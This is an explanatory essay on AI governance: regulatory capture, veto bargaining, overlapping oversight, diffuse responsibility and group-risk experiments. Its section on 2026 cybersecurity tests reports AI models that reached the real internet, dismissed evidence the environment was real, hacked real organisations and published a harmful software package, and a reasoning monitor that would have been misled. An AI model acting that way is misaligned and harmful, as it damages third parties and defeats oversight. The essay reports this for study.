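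Stigler's main concern was *entry-barrier capture*, in which established companies use regulation to keep rivals out. A $50 million licensing process costs a developer with $10 billion in revenue only 0.5% of it, but would ruin a developer with $20 million. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In their example, federal banking agencies exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. This was a case of *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law.

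For catastrophic risk, corrosive capture is the more direct threat because it removes protection. Entry barriers raise prices, but they might slow a race, since Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams usually means less danger. However, the barriers also leave a smaller group of companies, which by Olson's logic can organise more easily to weaken the rules later.

The two kinds of capture also need different remedies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies, and that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. This is a reasonable way to address entry barriers, but it does little about corrosive capture, where the industry wants fewer rules. Liability also adds little deterrence against a catastrophe.

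### How a veto limits an agreement

International rules face a further obstacle because states usually have to consent to them. The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in 1980 that when an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and each judges it only on its merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. Underdal called this the *law of the least ambitious program*, and the result is also known as a *lowest-common-denominator outcome*.

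Suppose three states are negotiating how strict AI testing should be. There is no rule yet, so strictness starts at 0. The reluctant state wants a strictness of 2, the middle state 5 and the strict state 9, and each prefers rules closer to the level it wants. The reluctant state will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is no further from 2 than 0 is. Under a *consensus rule*, a single objection defeats a decision, so the states can't agree on anything above 4. All three prefer 2 to anything lower, so they should agree on a level between 2 and 4.

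The outcome depends on who controls the agenda. If the reluctant state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 2 and the others accept. If the strict state can, it proposes 4, or a fraction less. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) uses a simple model to show that the order of voting can have a similar effect. Suppose the states vote on 3 and, if that fails, on 2. The reluctant state vetoes 3, knowing that the others will then accept 2 rather than nothing. If they vote on 2 first, the other two veto it, and the reluctant state accepts 3.

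Side payments, such as money or access to technology, can move the deal up within this range and sometimes beyond it. If the deal moves from 4 to 5, the reluctant state loses one unit and the other two gain one unit each, so they could compensate it and still gain. Beyond 5, the middle state also loses, and the strict state's gain no longer covers both losses. Hovi and Sprinz describe a European directive on pollution from large power plants, which needed unanimous approval in the 1980s and which Britain was the main state to resist. Other members won over Britain's former allies with compensation, and Britain, now isolated, eventually made concessions.

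Under majority voting, the middle and strict states can outvote the reluctant one and adopt 5. The strict state could even get 9 if it controlled the agenda, because the middle state prefers 9 to no rule. Negotiations over catalytic converters for small cars in Europe stalled under unanimity and succeeded after a switch to majority voting. But unanimity or consensus remains common. In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, these rules made up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those used in practice.

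A state has a veto only if the agreement can't work without it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States rejected it. An AI agreement might suffer little if a state with no frontier developer or large data centres refused to sign, but it could be nearly useless if a state that hosts a leading developer refused.

The same reasoning applies within countries. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) uses the term for any person or body that must agree before policy can change, such as the American president, House and Senate. The *winset* is the set of policies that all of them prefer to the present one. In the example, it runs from 0 to 4. Adding a fourth state that wanted 0.5 would shrink it to the range from 0 to 1, while adding one that wanted 7 would change nothing. Large changes therefore become harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences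 move further apart.

Vetoes that delay a safety rule can also protect it from erosion once it is adopted. If a rule of 4 is in force and repeal needs consensus, the reluctant state can't reduce it to 2, because the other two would object. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the United Nations sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked them, but lifting them later required nine votes and no veto.

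That protection ends if the rule expires after five years, because the alternative is then 0 again and the reluctant state recovers its bargaining power. A state that can leave the agreement with little loss has the same advantage. The rule may also weaken without any change to its wording. Suppose it covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the rule won't cover those models, and a single veto can stop the other states from updating it.

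Deadlock can also make capture easier. Tsebelis expects agencies and courts to act more independently when legislators struggle to pass new laws. Carpenter and Moss suggest that corrosive capture often accompanies such independence, because an agency can drift from its legal duties without approval from voters or the legislature.

### The developer outside the rules

Majority voting removes the veto, but an outvoted state may stay outside the agreement, along with its developers. How much this matters depends on how individual efforts combine. One extreme is the *weakest-link* problem, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the others achieves nothing.

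AI risk comes close to this when one developer is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose nine developers under a safety rule each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth, outside the rule, has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the year is 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 94.1%. The total risk is therefore about 5.9%. Improvements to the rule have very different effects depending on whom they reach:

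| Change | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Halve the risk from the nine covered developers | 5.4% |
| Eliminate the risk from the nine | 5.0% |
| Halve the risk from the uncovered developer | 3.4% |
| Halve the risk from all ten | 2.9% |
| Bring the uncovered developer down to 0.1% | 1.0% |

A perfect rule that covers only nine of the ten developers does less good than a mediocre one that covers all ten. This is the best argument for accepting a lowest-common-denominator agreement, provided that it changes what the most dangerous developer does. Over ten years, the risk is about 45% if nothing changes and about 10% if the tenth developer becomes as safe as the others.

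Stricter rules can backfire. If one of the nine moved abroad to escape them and became as dangerous as the tenth, total risk would rise to about 10.5% a year. But the case for universal coverage is weaker if the uncovered developer is far behind. If its risk were also only 0.1%, halving the risk from the other nine would cut total risk from 1.0% to about 0.55%. Governments would then have some time to reduce the risk from their own developers before the uncovered one catches up.

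Gaps can persist despite many agreements. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term *regime complex* in 2004 for a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. They studied the rules on plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, conservation, trade and intellectual property all applied to the same seeds. Governments took their proposals to whichever forum favoured them, and sometimes created conflicting rules in one forum to force a change in another. An AI regime complex could have the same problems. More forums wouldn't ensure wider coverage either, because three agreements with 50 member states between them might all apply to the same nine developers.

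### The case for many authorities

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, took a more favourable view of overlap. She studied *polycentric governance*, in which many independent authorities make decisions at different levels. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments, she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments often served residents at least as well as large ones. She later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. Ostrom argued that many authorities can try different solutions, copy what works and make up for one another's failures. She therefore thought cities and countries shouldn't wait for a global treaty before acting on climate change.

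For AI, the argument is strongest where several authorities can each stop the same dangerous model. If three regulators each have a 70% chance of recognising the danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will recognise it is about 97%. A developer would also have to capture all three to be sure that none would stop the model. But if all three must agree to remove the model from the market, the chance of removal is only about 34%, because any one of them can veto it.

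Having several regulators does not guarantee independent checks. Three regulators that rely on the same developer's test results may all miss the same danger, in which case the second and third add almost no protection. None of them helps with a developer outside their jurisdictions. Many of the successful communities Ostrom studied could watch their members and keep outsiders away from the resource, but an AI catastrophe could spread from a country that took no part in the arrangement. Ostrom recognised similar problems in climate policy, including free riding and the movement of polluting activity to places with weaker rules.

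Overlap can also tempt each authority to rely on the others. If each of the three regulators checks less because it expects another to catch what it misses, its chance of recognising the danger might fall from 70% to 30%. The chance that at least one of them recognises it would then be about 66%, lower than the 70% chance with a single careful regulator.

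## Responsibility shared among many contributors

When several authorities oversee the same AI model, it is also harder to hold any one of them responsible after an accident. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Thompson, writing about governments, preferred to ask of each person whether something they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. The usual responses are to blame whoever was in charge, who may have known nothing about the decision, or to blame everybody, which treats the clerk who typed an order like the adviser who pushed for it. An official who says that somebody else would have done it anyway is disputing that they helped cause the outcome. An official who pleads ignorance or orders from above is disputing that they acted knowingly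 and freely, though ignorance is a poor excuse if it was their job to find out.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, pointed out in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) that each person's share of responsibility seems to shrink as more people take part. The harm stays the same size, so after a disaster in a large organisation, everyone involved can feel that they did little wrong.

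Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. The manufacturer had replaced safety hardware with software and assured a hospital that an overdose was impossible. Operators had learned to continue treatment despite the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. Nissenbaum described three further obstacles to accountability: engineers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

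"Responsibility" can be used in four senses here. *Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm, which here includes the programmer, the manufacturer and the operator. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, and an operator who had good reason to trust the manufacturer's assurance deserves little. *Legal responsibility* is what a court will enforce, so a manufacturer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. *Forward-looking responsibility* is the duty to make sure that something doesn't happen, or doesn't happen again, and somebody can take it on without having caused anything.

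### When everyone does their own job

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, and colleagues used distinctions like these to define the problem more precisely. They say it arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual member is.

Suppose one company releases a chatbot that can coach novices through laboratory work, after tests show that it can't design a dangerous virus. Another releases a biological design program, after tests show that novices can't make what it designs. Both companies have followed their safety frameworks, but together they have given novices a capability that neither could have released alone without breaking its own rules. Nobody had a duty to test the two products together.

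Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers are too quick to declare gaps in responsibility. If two companies' products combine to cause harm, a company that knew about the other's product could have foreseen the combination and would deserve some of the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related dispute. Blaming a whole group may be unfair to members who did no direct harm, but not blaming it may make it harder to prevent serious harms that many people cause together. For catastrophic risk, who deserves blame matters less than whether anyone had the job of preventing the outcome.

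### Why extra guards can reduce security

Having more people check is an obvious response, but it can backfire. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan on guarding nuclear sites, describes three ways this can happen. Guards may shirk because they assume a colleague is watching, a tendency that psychologists study in bystander experiments. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. And one cause can defeat all the guards at once, especially if one of them is working for the thieves. In 1984, for example, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was killed by her own bodyguards.

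Suppose each guard has a 10% chance of missing an intruder and a 1% chance of being a traitor who lets the intruder in. With one guard, the intruder succeeds 10.9% of the time. A second guard reduces this to about 3.0%, because two honest guards rarely miss the same intruder. But a third raises it to 3.1%, because the added risk of a traitor outweighs the reduced risk that every guard misses the intruder. With ten guards it is 9.6%, nearly as high as with one.

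Redundancy still helps when the backups are few and fail for different reasons, as with the second guard. AI testing involves a similar trade-off, because every outside tester needs access to a powerful model, often with some safeguards switched off.

### Who holds which duty

Six kinds of organisation commonly share the work of keeping an AI model safe. Laws and contracts differ, but a typical division looks like this:

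| Contributor | Main duty | What it may take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to behave safely, test it and decide whether to release it | The evaluator's test environment and results |
| Evaluator | Design sound tests, contain the model and report what it did | The developer's description of the model |
| Cloud provider | Secure the computers and respond to signs of misuse | The customer's account of what it is running |
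| Deployer, such as a bank using the model | Keep the model to suitable tasks and supervise it | The developer's safety claims |
| Regulator | Set rules and enforce them | The developer's reports |
| Standards body | Define an adequate test | Industry experts' views on what is feasible |

Each contributor can take reasonable care over its own duty and still depend on a claim that nobody has checked.

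### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Irregular tests unreleased models for several competing developers. In its exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, models from four developers instead reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. Irregular supplied the test environments, and Anthropic's instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also put no limits on where a model could search.

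In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's staff normally check invented names against real ones but missed this match. Irregular also pointed out that the models had received the simulated target's internal addresses, which showed where to look but did not restrict the models to those addresses.

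Both companies missed chances to catch the fault. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its security, but it conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It said that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when the test is going to plan.

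The earliest known break-in dates from January, but nobody noticed for months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an unrelated test. On 23 July Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and started to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

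Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's model, too, had attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Irregular told Google in late July about break-ins by its Gemini model in May, but that Google did not disclose them publicly then. The Wall Street Journal made the case public in September. Google said that the affected organisations had been told and that no damage was done.

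Four developers had all hired the same outside tester, Irregular, so one mistake could defeat what looked like four separate safety arrangements. Irregular argued that because the cases had a common cause, they were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also criticised Irregular for giving no dates or named owners for its planned fixes. Irregular did not give a total number of incidents either. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the firm's spokesperson declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

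The models' own behaviour makes it harder to assign blame. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it attributed more of the failure to the models. It thought they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

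This moves some responsibility from the company that left the connection open to the company that trained the models. Training could make a difference, since in a simulated version of the exercise Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The assessment also found the kind of failure that worried Sagan. An automated monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

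By Thompson's two questions, both companies helped cause the break-ins, and ignorance only partly excuses them. Neither knew the connection was open, but both could have found out. Legal responsibility remained unsettled in August, when none of the companies answered The Record's questions about possible legal action by the victims. Forward-looking responsibility was the only kind that anyone clearly accepted. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

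Responsibility was easier to trace in a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so nobody had to work out who opened the connection. The Record noted that the institute's report named the models and gave the number of incidents and the times when staff detected them.

### The strike on Minab

Responsibility is harder to trace when the facts are secret. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir maintains that there is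 no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts could all be true. Software can work as designed but rely on old data, an officer can approve a target because the software listed it, and a developer may be unable to see what a military customer does with its model. Nobody outside the Pentagon can apply Thompson's questions until it discloses who received the warnings and who had the power to stop the strike.

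### Giving somebody the job

Remedies work best if they settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) therefore treats the problem of many hands as one of organisational design. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had written statements of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An AI developer could likewise require a named officer to certify before each test that the environment is sealed. The officer could not later plead ignorance, because checking would have been part of the job. But an Anthropic officer might have relied on Irregular's assurance when signing. Naming officers only settles in advance who will be blamed, unless they can also inspect the other company's systems and stop a test.

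Liability can give companies a reason to run safety checks. Suppose four companies run a test that has a 10% chance of causing $30 million in damage, and a check costing $1 million would prevent that damage. The expected damage is $3 million, so the check is worth making. But if a court would divide the damages equally, each company expects to lose only $750,000, and none will pay for the check alone. If one company is liable for all the damage, it will spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million.

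Under *strict liability*, which Nissenbaum recommended for consumer software, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so they can be compensated even when everybody took reasonable care. *Joint and several liability* lets victims recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, so they needn't work out who did what. But this rule may not get the check done, because if the company that pays can recover the others' shares, each still expects to lose $750,000.

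The four could also agree to pay $250,000 each for the check. Contracts between developers and testers can do something similar. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to verifying the environment's isolation before every evaluation, stating which systems are off limits and monitoring each run as it happens. Anthropic follows the same practices internally. But its terms don't cover the tests that an evaluator runs for a competitor, even on the same equipment.

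Incident reporting did more than any other remedy to expose the faults of 2026. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's search revealed the fault to Irregular, which then had other clients to warn. If somebody had noticed and reported the January incident, the developers might have avoided those in April and May. Legal deadlines for reporting differ between jurisdictions, but none of them helps if nobody detects the incident.

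This is one reason to give a single body the duty to look at the whole. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The investigation was useful even before it began, because while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

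METR agreed to investigate the incidents of only one of the four developers, Anthropic, and an investigator hired by a company is limited by the terms the company accepts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for an earlier engagement, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the review's conclusions did not change. A public investigator like those for air crashes could demand records from Irregular and all its clients, and publish without any company's permission.

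Concentrating responsibility is also dangerous. If one body alone decides whether a test is safe, a single error can decide the outcome, and companies that want laxer testing have only one body to capture. Dispersed authority did some good in 2026. The software repository's security system removed the harmful package after about an hour, long before Anthropic or Irregular knew about it, and one developer began its search only because another had made a disclosure.

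This is a strong argument for spreading the power to intervene, but a weaker one for spreading the duty to check. Several organisations can each have the power to stop a dangerous test while one of them remains responsible for confirming that the environment is sealed. This will cause some unnecessary stoppages, since any nervous participant can halt a safe test. The responsible organisation must also carry out the check every time, rather than assume the environment is sealed because no one else has objected.

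## Laboratory experiments on groups that share a danger

People who share a danger may each leave preventing it to somebody else, and experimenters can measure how often this happens. In some experiments, one person can protect the whole group, much as one employee could report a fault that affects several AI developers. In others, the group is safe only if many members contribute, as when several developers would all have to slow down.

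### When one volunteer is enough

Diekmann (1985) analysed the simplest case in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone in a group of N people gets a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would therefore rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

Suppose the players are all alike and can't talk. Let q be the chance that any one of them fails to act. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who doesn't act gets b unless the other N − 1 players also fail to act, so waiting is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two choices are equally good, which requires q^(N−1) = c/b. Each person therefore fails to act with probability

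q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)),

and nobody acts with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, each of two people acts 90% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 1%. With ten people, each acts only about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 7.7%. That chance approaches 10% as the group grows. Nobody gains from the free riding, since each player gets b − c on average, the same as by always acting.

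Real people follow only half of this prediction. Franzen ran the game in 1995 with 203 subjects and a cost of half the benefit, which makes the prediction much bleaker. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, give the results, shown here for five of the eight group sizes beside the equilibrium:

| Group size | Volunteers, predicted | Volunteers, actual | No volunteer, predicted | No volunteer, actual |
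|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

Individuals tended to volunteer less in larger groups, but the large groups almost always had at least one volunteer. Goeree and Holt explain this with "noise", meaning mistakes, kindness and anything else that makes people depart from strict calculation. If each of 100 people has even a 5% chance of acting regardless of the payoffs, the chance that nobody acts is only about 0.6%. The pattern seems to persist with practice. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), by Goeree, Holt and Smith, subjects played repeatedly, and larger groups again had fewer volunteers per head but failed less often. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this is the usual result in such experiments.

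Groups are less likely to have a volunteer when they are small and volunteering costs more. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gave 648 subjects a single decision about whether to volunteer, with a benefit of €10. All 16 groups of 15 or more people had a volunteer, whether volunteering cost €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had one when it cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. Frontier AI has few leading developers, and raising an alarm can be expensive for them, so the groups of three are probably the better comparison.

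### Bystanders in an emergency

Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help when they think others could. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student couldn't find out whether anybody else was helping. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out. This fell to 62% among those who thought there was one other listener, and 31% among those who thought there were four.

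The victim's chance of getting help changed much less. If each of n people helps independently with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n, which gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Each person was less likely to help in a larger group, but the additional people almost exactly offset this. If individual willingness had fallen slightly less, the victim would have been more likely to get help from the larger group.

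But larger groups would have been slower to respond. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had responded, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. The students who never responded didn't seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to respond. For a fast-moving danger, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, such a delay could matter as much as a refusal to act.

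Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced individuals' helping moderately, by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the bystanders knew one another and in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these faster.

In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, which the British Psychological Society described, the effect of having a companion depended on how dangerous the situation looked. When a skinny man threatened a woman, 50% of subjects who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When the man was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people decided independently at these rates, the woman's chance of getting help from at least one of them would be about 12% in the mild case, compared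 with 50% from a lone bystander, and 64% in the dangerous case, compared with 44%. An ambiguous test result from an AI model is more like the mild case. Several organisations may see it, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, so most did nothing. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The conflicts ranged from mild quarrels to serious violence. The study counted even a calming gesture as intervening, so it measured whether anyone tried to help, not whether the attempt worked.

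These results are encouraging for tasks that one willing person can complete, such as publishing a warning, but not for preventing a catastrophe that a single reckless developer could cause.

### When the group has to reach a target

Joint restraint is harder because one volunteer can't supply it. Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied this with a game about climate change, whose rules appear in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

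A fair share of the target is €20. The expected earnings show why the level of risk should matter:

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

When the risk of loss is 10%, paying to prevent it leaves the group worse off on average than taking the risk, so missing the target doesn't show that cooperation broke down. When the risk is 90%, reaching the target is worth five times as much as doing nothing. Groups contributed more when the risk was high, but only about half of them reached the target even then.

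*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail. If the members of a group give €19 each, they collect €114, just short of the target, and at 90% risk each can expect to keep only €2.10, less than if they had all given nothing. A pivotal process could fail in the same way if it adopts most of the necessary protections but not quite enough.

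### Why an uncertain danger point is worse

Milinski's players knew the exact threshold they had to reach. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared groups that knew the threshold with groups that knew only the range it lay in. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises experiments of this kind, reports that groups coordinate well when they know the threshold, but that when they don't, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed.

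Milinski's game can show why. Suppose the risk is 90% and the other five players have given €100 between them. If the target is known to be €120, the last player's €20 decides whether the group reaches it. A player who gives the €20 keeps another €20 for certain, while one who withholds it has a 90% chance of losing all €40 and so keeps an average of €4. A player who trusts the others to give their €100 should therefore pay.

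Suppose instead that the target is equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180. A fund of €120 then has an even chance of reaching it, and the last player's €20 raises that chance only from a third to a half. That player ends up with €11 on average by giving the €20 and €16 by keeping it. Every player has the same incentive to keep the money, and if they all do, each can expect only €4. Uncertainty about the target therefore turns an assurance game, in which players will contribute if they trust the others to, into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

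Nobody knows what level of capability would make an AI model catastrophic, so agreements on AI resemble the uncertain version of the experiment. Better measurement could help even if some uncertainty remained. If research narrowed the range to between €90 and €150, giving €20 would still be worth €11, but the value of giving nothing would fall to €10. Governments could also agree on an exact limit, such as an amount of computing used in training. But developers would know that the danger might begin at a different level, so they would have little reason to respect the limit unless they were penalized for breaking it.

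The same summary reports that groups cooperate more when they fear a threshold, even one whose location is uncertain, than when the damage has no threshold.

### Talking, punishing and leading

Talking solves the volunteer's dilemma fairly easily, because the group can choose one person to act. Diekmann found a definite answer to how a rational player should behave only when players could communicate freely. In a threshold game, talking can also keep willing players from giving up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players could signal how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders ignored the signals, but the signals kept cooperative players investing after their group had fallen behind. Groups therefore did better with the signals, even when their members came from different cultures.

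That limit matters most when the threshold is uncertain. In the example, a player who fully believes the others' promises still gains €5 on average by withholding, so somebody has to impose a penalty.

Punishment can itself be a volunteer's dilemma, because one member bears the burden of confronting a rule-breaker and everybody benefits. Laboratory subjects who all had to give up the same amount to punish became less willing to do so as their group grew. When one member could punish at a smaller loss than the others, the group left the job to that member without any discussion. This modest form of leadership suggests that an AI agreement would be easier to enforce if one government could punish violations with little loss to itself, for example because it controls the supply of chips. Having such a government would help much less if its own developers were breaking the rules.

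### A game about AI development

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment that came closest to testing AI development. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one rival for a prize worth £2. Subjects responded to a rival's unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, and they often chose the unsafe option even when it could bring a 90% risk of losing their earnings. Their general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

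The results are less firm than the abstract suggests. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the finding about unsafe replies. The finding was strong in their main regression but fell just short of statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned. They also added the version with a 10% maximum risk later, and the paper's results for it are inconsistent. One comparison shows more unsafe play at the higher risks than at 10%, while the regressions weakly suggest the opposite.

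Because unsafe play endangered only the player's own earnings, the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to protect everyone else.

### From small sums to companies and states

An uncertain threshold creates the same incentive in negotiations between governments as it does in the laboratory, but the percentages from the experiments transfer much less well. A success rate of one-half among people playing with €40 is almost no help in estimating the odds that states will agree to limit AI.

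These experiments could make cooperation on AI risk look either harder or easier than it is. Governments and companies can sign contracts, hire experts and deal with one another for years, which should make cooperation easier than it is among strangers. But players in the threshold games risk their own money on stated odds, while an AI developer would impose most of the harm from a catastrophe on other people and can dispute whether the risk exists.

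People volunteer less in larger groups in the laboratory, but not always outside it. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired 2,142 online workers to check comments for hate speech. They then asked each team for a volunteer to check 30 more, and promised the whole team a bonus of €0.90 if anyone agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told other workers that the extra task had no purpose beyond the money, people in larger teams did volunteer less. Engineers who believe that their safety work matters might likewise do it without waiting for colleagues, but nobody in this experiment risked losing a lead over a competitor by volunteering.

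## Interviews, text analysis and spending records on regulatory capture

Researchers can seldom study regulatory capture through experiments, so they interview people who work in policy, analyse what companies and journalists publish, and examine spending records. They have found many attempts to influence AI policy but much less evidence that these attempts changed any rules.

### How companies influence policy

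*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone at a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

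| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives press their case with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones |
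| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers because of their prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and events and befriend journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and investors fund campaigns or offer officials favours |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess |

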